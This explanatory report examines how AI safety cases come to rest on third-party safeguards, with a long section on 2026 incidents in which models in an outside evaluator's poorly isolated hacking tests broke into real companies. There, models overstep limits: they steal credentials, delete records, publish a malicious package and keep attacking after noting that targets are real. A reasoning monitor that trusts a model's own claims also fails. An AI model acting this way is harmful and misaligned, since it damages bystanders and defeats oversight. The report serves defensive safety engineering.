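# AI deployments that depend on safeguards maintained by third parties

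## What a safety case is and how it comes to rest on other people's safeguards

Companies that deploy an AI system usually add protections outside the model. For example, a filter may screen requests and replies, the system may run its code in a sealed environment, or people may review what it has done. Each of these is a safeguard (engineers also say "layer"), meaning anything that prevents, blocks, detects or limits harm from the system. Often the company rents its safeguards or gets them bundled with something else, while another organisation runs them and can change or withdraw them. If the company then argues that its system is safe, part of its argument depends on equipment and staff that it does not control and may never have seen.

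An established form for such an argument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry, and companies in aviation, defence and car-making have since taken it up. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which are AI companies' policies for managing severe risks. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, found little empirical evidence on how effective safety cases are, though most practitioners consider them effective.

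### Who does what

A developer trains the model. A model host runs it on its own servers and sells access to it. Some developers host their own models, and cloud companies host models made by others. A deployer uses the model in a product or in its own business. An evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities or weak protections, often before release. A maintainer is the organisation that runs a safeguard and can change or withdraw it. A safeguard is external when a safety case depends on it but another organisation maintains it, and the organisation that owns the safety case is the relying party. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer is also a relying party if it hires an evaluator and relies on the evaluator's test environment to keep a model off the internet.

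Suppose a firm sells an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to write and run data-analysis programs for customers. The firm didn't train its own model. It pays a host for access to one, and the service includes a content filter, a separate program that screens text for dangerous requests. The agent runs its programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet, which the firm rents from a second company. A third company supplies reviewers, who read the agent's logs when something looks odd and can halt a job. The harm the firm most wants to avoid is the agent breaking into a computer system without authorisation. A customer might ask it to do this, or it might do it unprompted during an ordinary task.

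### The parts of the argument

The firm's main claim is that the chance of such a break-in is acceptably low. Its argument supports that claim with smaller ones: the filter blocks requests for attacks, the sandbox stops the agent from reaching outside systems, and the reviewers catch most of what remains. Evidence for these might be test results, the sandbox company's configuration records or a sample of reviewers' past decisions. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving, for example that the sandbox company keeps outgoing connections shut. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim fail. For example, the sandbox company may have opened one connection last month so that its customers could download software packages. This would count even if the agent had attacked nobody, because the firm would no longer have grounds for saying that it couldn't.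 Engineers often draw this as a diagram in a standard notation.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case slightly differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their worked sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. They put assumptions about how well safeguards work under scope, which sets out the conditions in which the case holds. In the sketch, these safeguards include an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to staff.

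That is a sensible place for such assumptions, but it means that if the sandbox company opens a connection, the firm's safety case will stop applying to the system customers are using, and nothing in the document will show this. Every test result in it will still be true, and every inference will still follow.

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most safety cases for advanced AI justify a release by reporting that testers found nothing wrong with the finished system. In other fields, safety engineers maintain the case from early design until the system goes out of service, and they use the term "paper safety" for a document that only formalizes a decision already made. Deployers that rely on external safeguards have particular reason to keep the case up to date, because the third parties who maintain those safeguards can change them a week after the case is signed.

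Deployers also get less help from the existing literature than developers do. Buhl and colleagues wrote for organisations that train complete models and explicitly excluded companies that build products on top of them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, write from the perspective of safety engineers who want to use someone else's general-purpose model, and observe that its development can be more complex than established assurance methods were meant to handle.

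### Layers and the ways they fail

The reason to put safeguards outside the model is ordinary engineering caution. Nobody knows exactly how a trained model works, so Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend that engineers treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs. They also call the alignment of such models an intractable problem. Many researchers would dispute that, but the case for outside checks requires only that models sometimes fail. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm.

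Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, counts supporting services as part of a safety system if their failure could impair it, and it names maintenance, testing and calibration among them. By that standard, the firm's sandbox includes the software, the people at the sandbox company who update it, and the procedure they follow.

A safeguard can fail open or fail closed. If the host's content filter crashes and the host's servers then pass every request to the model, the filter has failed open. If the servers reject every request until somebody repairs the filter, it has failed closed. Failing closed is safer for the public but worse for business, so a maintainer that needs to keep its customers has some reason to prefer failing open. Customers complain within minutes when a service rejects everything, but a filter that has failed open can go unnoticed for longer, because to the firm it looks the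 same as a working filter that has had nothing to block.

The second kind of trouble is an unrevealed failure, one that shows no sign until somebody tests the safeguard or needs it. Chemical plants have faced this problem for decades because their emergency shutdown systems sit idle most of the time. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that the longer a shutdown system goes without a check, the more likely it is to have developed a dangerous fault, and that this likelihood keeps growing until someone reveals the fault and repairs it. The remedy is a proof test, a deliberate check that the safeguard still does its job. In an appendix on test intervals, HSE describes the aim as finding dangerous failures before a real demand reveals them.

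Defence in depth is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which two or more safeguards fail from a single cause. If the firm's host and its sandbox company both rent machines in the same data centre, one outage there may disable both the filter and the sandbox. If the reviewers read only the logs that the filter flags, they will have nothing to read when the filter fails open, because it then flags nothing. HSE advises plant designers to guard against these failures with diverse technology, physical separation, and independent utilities and maintenance. Such independence is hard to arrange when a deployer can't see whom its suppliers buy from.

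### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is the classic example of a hidden dependence on a safeguard. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

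AECL had made two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company called CGR. The partners built both by adding a computer to older CGR designs. The computer made the machines more convenient to use, but the hardware could run without it, and the partners kept the hardware's interlocks, devices that physically prevent operation when something is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. It reused software routines from both earlier machines and chose not to duplicate all of their hardware protections, since the software could now do the monitoring. The Therac-25 still had a system that cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but it relied largely on software to watch the electron beam, which the Therac-20 had done with independent circuits.

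In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. Leveson and Turner explain that after such a fast correction, one part of the program could register the change while another missed it, leaving the machine's settings mismatched. The software appears to have had no check for this. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. Engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, spent a day on the machine and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later it happened again to another patient. Both patients died. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist worked through the operator's keystrokes with her and practised until he could type fast enough to trigger the error at will.

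After word of the fault reached users of the older Therac-20, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for it in his own machine, which was used for teaching. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of correcting their typing triggered the same bug that had killed patients in Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug only blew fuses and tripped breakers.

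By protecting patients, the interlocks had also concealed the fault. The Therac-20's clean record came from the software and the circuits together, so it did not show that the software was safe on its own. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the new machine used Therac-20 routines. The company's 1983 safety analysis came close to exposing the gap. However, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It then gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, without justification.

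Leveson and Turner link this bug to only two of the six overdoses, the ones in Tyler, and they warn against attributing any such accident to a single cause. Engineers continued to move protection into software after the Therac-25. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them, which again makes a common-cause failure possible.

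### Silent dependence

Silent dependence is reliance on an external safeguard that is unstated, or stated but not checked. It takes three forms. The December 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot north of London illustrates most of them, because the site's operator relied on contractors and suppliers for its protection. A tank overflowed and more than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, and an independent switch that should have shut off the flow was inoperable. *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator of major hazard sites, explains why both failed.

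In the first form, nobody at the relying party has written the assumption down. The switch had a test lever that only a padlock held in its working position. The supplier did not pass this on. The contractor who installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was meant to deter tampering, and left it off. The site tested the switch periodically, and each test left the lever either in the inoperable position or free to drop into it. The operator had a safeguard, a maintainer and a testing routine, but nobody on site knew that the safeguard depended on the padlock.

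An assumption can also be written down without anyone taking responsibility for it. In 2004 an independent auditor wrote that the people who managed contractors at Buncefield should be competent to do so, and that riskier contracts required greater competence. This plainly applied to the contract for maintaining the gauge. The regulator found that little, if anything, was done in response. The site assessed its contractors' use of personal protection but not their technical ability. The gauge stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion, and nobody established why.

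In the third form, someone is responsible for the assumption, but nobody checks it. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, had a letter from AECL saying that modifications to its Therac-25 had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient developed strange striped burns a few months later, the staff considered her heating pad as a possible cause and did not believe the machine could be at fault. They could not investigate the machine themselves, and AECL told them that an overdose was impossible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies need outside auditors because users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify whether promised safeguards exist.

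These three kinds of assumption need different fixes. Someone has to discover an unwritten assumption, which may take an awkward conversation with a supplier. An orphaned assumption needs a named person responsible for it, and an unchecked one needs a test.

The case in which each organisation believes the other is providing the protection is arguably worse than any of them. At Buncefield the installer relied on the supplier to tell it anything important about the switch, the supplier never asked what the switch was for, and the site operator oversaw neither closely enough to notice. Similarly, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

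The firm with the data-analysis agent could end up in the same position without its staff recognising any carelessness. Its host might tune the content filter for chat and expect anyone who runs an agent to restrict the agent's actions separately, while the firm assumes the filter covers actions too. Both assumptions are reasonable, but neither party has checked with the other. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar case, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, and attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator.

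## Test environments run by an outside evaluator

Irregular, an outside evaluator in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack before their developers release them. In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during Irregular's tests. The developers had expected the test environment to keep the models off the internet, but it had a working connection. Anthropic and Irregular both overlooked the connection from January, when the earliest known break-in happened, until late July.

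### Why laboratories test models without safeguards

Anthropic's released models come with classifiers, content filters that block prohibited hacking work. A test with the classifiers switched on would mostly measure the classifiers. Laboratories take the safeguards off to find out what the underlying model can do, partly so they can judge how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI (2026) allows this in some outside tests, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also does it. The Claude models in Irregular's tests ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training, which is meant to make a model behave well without outside checks.

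The usual format is a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides secret text (the "flag") on another machine in the network, and tells the model to break in and retrieve it by any method it can find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that such exercises favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

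The tester is asking a capable model to attack whatever stands between it and the flag, with nothing screening its actions. Everyone else is safe only because the model can't reach them. Anthropic acknowledged this in July, writing that running without safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A safety case for the test itself would therefore rest almost entirely on isolation. Irregular maintained that isolation, and the three laboratories relied on it.

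Laboratories run many such tests themselves. Anthropic says it also hires partners for an independent assessment and for more varied scenarios than it could build alone. 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by CNBC, quotes an industry executive who counts Irregular, then about three years old, among the few organisations with the skills for this work. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes at least thousands of simulations before a release, across several models, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

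### The open connection

Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but in the affected tests the models could reach the internet.

Anthropic has called the cause both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", which suggest different faults. A misconfiguration means that somebody meant to close the connection but set it up wrongly. In a misunderstanding, the two companies had different ideas of what the set-up was supposed to be. Irregular's statements are consistent with both. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg his company had not configured the isolation controls for the tests. But Irregular also says that some tests need internet access, and it lists documenting each test's set-up and assumptions more clearly with customers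 among its lessons from the affair. If some environments are open on purpose, an engineer who finds an open connection can't tell that it is a fault without a record of what the customer expected.

The tests depended on an assumption that was in the prompt of every affected run, and nobody had checked it. Anthropic concedes that carefully validating all internet paths before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

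Anthropic's false statement also gave the model a reason to think, on reaching a real company's website, that the site was fake. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic's new requirements for its partners include wording such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.

### What happened in the seven runs

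Anthropic has identified seven runs in which a Claude model got out of its test environment and attacked real systems. In each run, the model worked actively for roughly 10 to 34 hours, so anyone watching live would have had time to step in.

In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this incident last and has studied it least. Its preliminary view is that the incident was no worse than the others.

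Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the target company that happened to match a real website's. When the model had difficulty reaching the simulated company, it found the real one online and broke in. It obtained credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but did not stop.

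Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but it missed this little-known domain. It now plans to run the check continuously, because someone could register a name after an engineer has chosen it.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry most Python programmers install software from. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure.

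In the last run, an internal research model that Anthropic has not released scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

When Anthropic published its first report on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had detected anything.

### How the fault came to light

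Anthropic found the open connection by searching its old transcripts, not by checking the test environment. The search was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on Thursday 23 July, found signs of internet access, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular on Monday, and on Wednesday Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. Meta also heard about its case from Irregular, according to 凤凰网科技.

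Lahav says that Irregular corrected the configuration the same day, so nearly all the danger came from the six months or so before anyone knew it needed correcting. The open connection was an unrevealed failure, and even several real demands on the isolation did not alert the people responsible.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it gave the search to an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found this batch, which included the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. So even after going public, Anthropic did not have a complete list of its tests with internet access.

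Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported in September that it had found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring because the scan recovered every case already known, but it is weaker evidence about cases that look different from those four.

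Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of turns. It says this is partly why they were hard to spot. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks, because attacking is the task, and most existing monitoring tools flag that legitimate activity as well.

Someone reading transcripts could reasonably have missed the incidents. At Irregular's rate, a reviewer who read 500 transcripts chosen at random would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing one. But that rate counts only the runs in which a model attacked a real target, not all the runs in which it could have. The open connection was much easier to find. Before the first run, an engineer could have tried to load an outside website from inside the environment. Network logs would also have helped, because a sealed environment should have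 no outside traffic except to the model's own servers. Any other outside traffic is a warning, even among many simulated attacks. The thousands of uneventful runs made the isolation look sound, but they showed only that most models had no reason to leave the environment.

### What OpenAI and Meta disclosed

OpenAI's account, published on 4 August, closely matches Anthropic's. Its models were taking capture-the-flag tests that were supposed to be sealed, and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI that it had identified no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

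Meta made its disclosure a day later and said much less. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much as other companies' models had, and promised a full retrospective. By mid-September, Ball (2026) had complained in *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta had written only fifteen words about the website its model breached.

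In a letter dated 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) attributes the open connection to Irregular but directs its criticism at Meta, questioning the company's containment, its real-time detection, and how it authorises tests with reduced guardrails. This focus seems right because, although Irregular ran the environment, Meta decided to put a model with reduced guardrails into it.

There may have been other cases. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company whether the three laboratories were the only customers affected. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty configurations or undisclosed incidents. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) lists Google as another customer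 but does not show that the fault reached Google's models. A single mistake by an evaluator that serves several laboratories can expose all of them, and each depends on the evaluator to disclose it.

### Anthropic's single layer

At the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment. It said it should also have had explicit boundaries in the prompt, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring able to intervene in real time.

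In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its own systems and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Among other measures, it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A similar rule in Irregular's environment would have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

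A relying party can easily overlook a test environment run by a supplier. Its security team starts with the machines the company owns, and the test environment is on the supplier's list instead. Anthropic correctly points out that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, but its models still attacked other companies.

In September Anthropic tested which other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents, and those that screen autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but the incidents were already known when Anthropic ran the tests, and capability tests are run without these classifiers.

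One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run to look for sabotage or egregious recklessness, did worse and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. The monitor was not an independent safeguard, because it could fail from the same cause as the model's own judgement.

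### One scenario or several

Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the fault extended. Irregular says the fault "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue Anthropic reported on 30 July. Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

The two accounts partly overlap. Irregular's post concentrates on the scenario with the duplicated company name, which models from more than one laboratory ran into, and a single scenario is a good description of those cases. However, the duplicated name explains only where the models went once they were online, not why they could get online, and it has no evident connection with the PyPI package. Irregular itself refers to "issues" in the plural and attributes most of them to internet access controls. The most likely reading is that something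 in the set-up left several scenarios open to the internet, and one of them also had the duplicated name.

How much a customer needs to re-examine depends on whether the fault lay in one scenario or several. If it lay in one, Irregular could withdraw that scenario and the rest of its tests would stand. If several scenarios were not properly isolated, the customer has reason to doubt the isolation of every test it has run in Irregular's environments until someone checks. Anthropic missed the January incident the first time it looked, which favours checking every test.

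### Operational failure or misalignment

Anthropic also revised its own assessment. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On that view, the models did as they were told but had been misinformed about where they were. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

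The case that a model explained away evidence it was on the real internet is strongest for Mythos 5, the model that published the package. Researchers edited the evidence it saw and restarted it from points in the original run. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model single results from the run, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. So the evidence was clear enough, and the model had been explaining it away. Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity for signs that it did not believe what it wrote, but describes that evidence as weak.

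Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's behaviour had seemed encouraging in July, because it stopped once it realised that its target was real. But when researchers restarted it from the same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

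Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario to compare newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. It is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

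Irregular does not think the incident reveals anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. The website with the duplicated name lacked common protections, and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a persuasive point about capability, but it has little bearing on behaviour, since weak defences can't explain why a model that knows the site is real keeps attacking it.

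Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. That is consistent with misalignment playing a part, because the open connection explains how the models reached real companies and misalignment helps explain why most of them carried on once they had. In July, a laboratory could have counted the model's own judgement as a second safeguard, arguing that it failed because the prompt misled the model and that a better prompt would restore it. After the September experiments, the laboratory would need much better evidence to count that judgement as a safeguard at all.

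Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

### Whether realistic tests need the internet

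Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it would be in their hands, and a laboratory might release it with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic accepts that some tests may need access but wants isolation to be the default. Irregular's argument doesn't excuse what happened in these tests, because the laboratories had intended them to be isolated and the models' instructions described them as isolated.

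AISI, the British institute, had deliberately opened the connection in its own tests, which went wrong the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people. It acknowledges that the institute had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Staff caught the activity within about three days, but the alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test.

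A narrower connection is a possible compromise, and AISI is now building finer network controls into its tests, but OpenAI's connection was already narrow before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's sealed environments could reach Artifactory, a package manager made by another company, which OpenAI hosted so that models could install software. The models found flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the open internet.

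## Content filters and model behaviour supplied by the model's host

In Irregular's tests, the laboratories deliberately switched off the content filters. Companies that build products on a model normally rely on the host's filter and on the refusals the developer trained into the model. The host can change either one without asking them. They see only what comes back through the API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive answers.

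### One request through a hosted filter

Suppose the firm with the data-analysis agent rents its model from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure runs each customer's request through a set of classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the main ones check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Optional classifiers check for other things, such as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The firm can't see what examples Microsoft trained the classifiers on.

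Azure then compares each rating with a threshold that the firm has chosen. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* had the descriptions of the "Low" and "High" settings reversed. It described "Low", which flags everything of low severity or worse, as "Least restrictive", and "High", which flags only the most severe content, as "Most restrictive". An engineer who relied on these descriptions to choose the strongest filter would choose the weakest.

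If the request crosses the threshold, Azure returns an error. Otherwise the model generates an answer, and the classifiers check that too. If the answer crosses the threshold, Azure withholds it or cuts it short, and gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. When a firm streams answers as the model generates them, a customer may have read the beginning before Azure cuts the answer off.

The firm can also ask for labels on content that Azure lets through. In the sample response in Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, each category has a severity level and a true-or-false value for whether Azure filtered the text. The response includes no numerical score or classifier version number. Two requests rated "low" therefore look identical even if one was nearly "medium". If the ratings drift, the firm can't tell whether its customers or the classifier changed.

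None of the categories on Microsoft's list covers breaking into computers, the harm this firm most wants to avoid. The model may still refuse such a request, and Microsoft separately monitors for misuse. But if the firm's safety case claims that "the filter blocks requests for attacks", the list does not support that claim. The firm could learn this by reading the documentation, without any testing.

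### When the filter is down

Azure's content filter fails open. If it is down or too slow, Microsoft says, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response then includes an error object with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". It otherwise looks normal and has status code 200, the web's standard signal for success. Microsoft advises customers to check for the error, which allows them to withhold the unfiltered answer. A firm that checks only the status code will not detect that the filter failed.

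Cloudflare, which screens internet traffic on its way to customers' websites, sells a filter for AI prompts. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* explains that the filter labels each prompt, setting a field to "true" if it finds an unsafe topic. Customers write their own rules to block, challenge or log prompts based on these labels.

On 27 October 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later, the company said it had identified the problem and was working on a fix. It did not say in either update whether unsafe prompts were getting through. The design suggests that some could have, because a rule that blocks prompts marked "true" will not block those the detector fails to mark. An intermittent fault is also harder to catch than a total one, since a customer who tests the filter with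 a single unsafe prompt may well see it blocked.

Other Cloudflare products have had similar trouble. Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026), a copy of a Cloudflare notice, reports that for 21 minutes in May the company did not correctly scan some AI prompts for leaks of confidential data. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes a much longer fault in the company's detection of automated visitors. The fault began before 1 April, and Cloudflare was still restoring the affected detections on 18 May.

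A filter can also keep running with less information than usual. During an outage in November 2025, Cloudflare kept delivering customers' email but lost access to a source of data on senders' reputations, so it detected spam less accurately. It saw no critical effect on customers (Cloudflare, 2025). The bot and email systems show that a customer can't safely treat a filter as either working or broken, though neither system is an AI content filter.

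### Changes without notice

In *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's question board, Donoher (2025) describes a prompt that asked a model on Azure to turn incident reports into structured data. The reports described injuries, and in July 2025 the content filter blocked the prompt as suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed every time with the same model and settings. A volunteer replied that Microsoft publishes no changelog for the classifiers and can adjust them without changing the API version. This is weak evidence about what Microsoft did, since it comes from one user's report and one volunteer's answer.

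If Microsoft did retune the filter, the change was probably an improvement, and Donoher noticed it because the filter had been blocking legitimate work.

There is much better evidence for Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a conversation. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with the same service before September 2020. Because the prompts were identical, any difference in scores came from the service. The number of prompts counted as toxic, meaning that they scored above 0.5, fell from 21,744 in the original scores to 11,676 in February 2023. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

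The researchers also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The toxicity results of 13 models changed, and one model rose from 35th place to 23rd although the model itself had not changed. A website that blocked comments above a fixed toxicity score would also have loosened its policy without anyone there deciding to.

Lower scores may well have been more accurate. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early tests Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A relying party still needs to know about an improvement, because its safety case rests on evidence about the old filter.

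Hosts have good reasons to change filters quickly. People invent new slurs and coded language, and attackers share jailbreaks within hours. A host that waited for every customer to approve an update would leave all of them exposed. Jigsaw ran an announcement group for Perspective but warned that it couldn't notify users of every update. Hosts might also argue that detailed release notes would help attackers.

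These are strong arguments against letting customers veto changes, but weaker arguments against notifying them. Cloudflare (2026) publishes even urgent changes to its conventional firewall rules. Its log for 30 October includes an emergency release, with a description of the new rule and its action. A retrained classifier is harder to describe than a firewall rule because it may treat millions of texts slightly differently. But a version number and a date would be enough to prompt a customer to test again, and would give an attacker almost no information.

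Hosts can also change the labels that customers' rules depend on. In May 2026, Cloudflare's filter sorted unsafe prompts into 14 coded categories, from S1 for violent crimes to S14 for abuse of code interpreters, the tools a model uses to run programs. By October, Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* field listed six named categories. Hacking now appears explicitly, under non-violent crime, but no category clearly covers code interpreter abuse. Unless Cloudflare translates the old codes, a rule that blocks "S14" no longer matches anything. A rule that blocks every unsafe topic would be safer, although the definition of "unsafe" has presumably changed too.

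### Requests that the filter does not cover

Azure's filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. If a customer dictates a request and the firm passes the transcript to an ordinary chat model, the filter screens it then. If the firm stores the transcript or sends it elsewhere, it may never pass through an Azure filter.

Agents have caused more confusion. In September 2025, Lasse (2025) asked on Microsoft's board how to attach a filter to an agent, and a moderator whom Microsoft lists as external staff answered that customers could attach filters only to the underlying model. That December, Klymok (2025) reported in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* that a filter attached to a model never triggered when the model was called through an agent, even after every category was tried. Another external staff moderator replied that the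 set-up was probably fine but that the filter might not be enforced when the model was called through an agent. Other users had reported much the same problem, and the moderator suggested using a newer version of the product or a separate filter.

Microsoft has since introduced filters for agents, which were still in preview as of June 2026. They cover only agents that customers build in Microsoft's agent service. They can also scan an agent's tool calls (the instructions it sends to other software) and the results, but only if the customer switches this on. A filter assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, a customer gives an agent a strict setting for violence in requests and final answers but no setting for tool calls, so Azure doesn't scan the tool calls for violence. For the data-analysis firm, a harmful action would most likely happen in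 a tool call.

A filter may also check only part of a request. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored just the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw left out of its published documentation. If a comment's only insult came after that point, the site owner would have seen an ordinary score.

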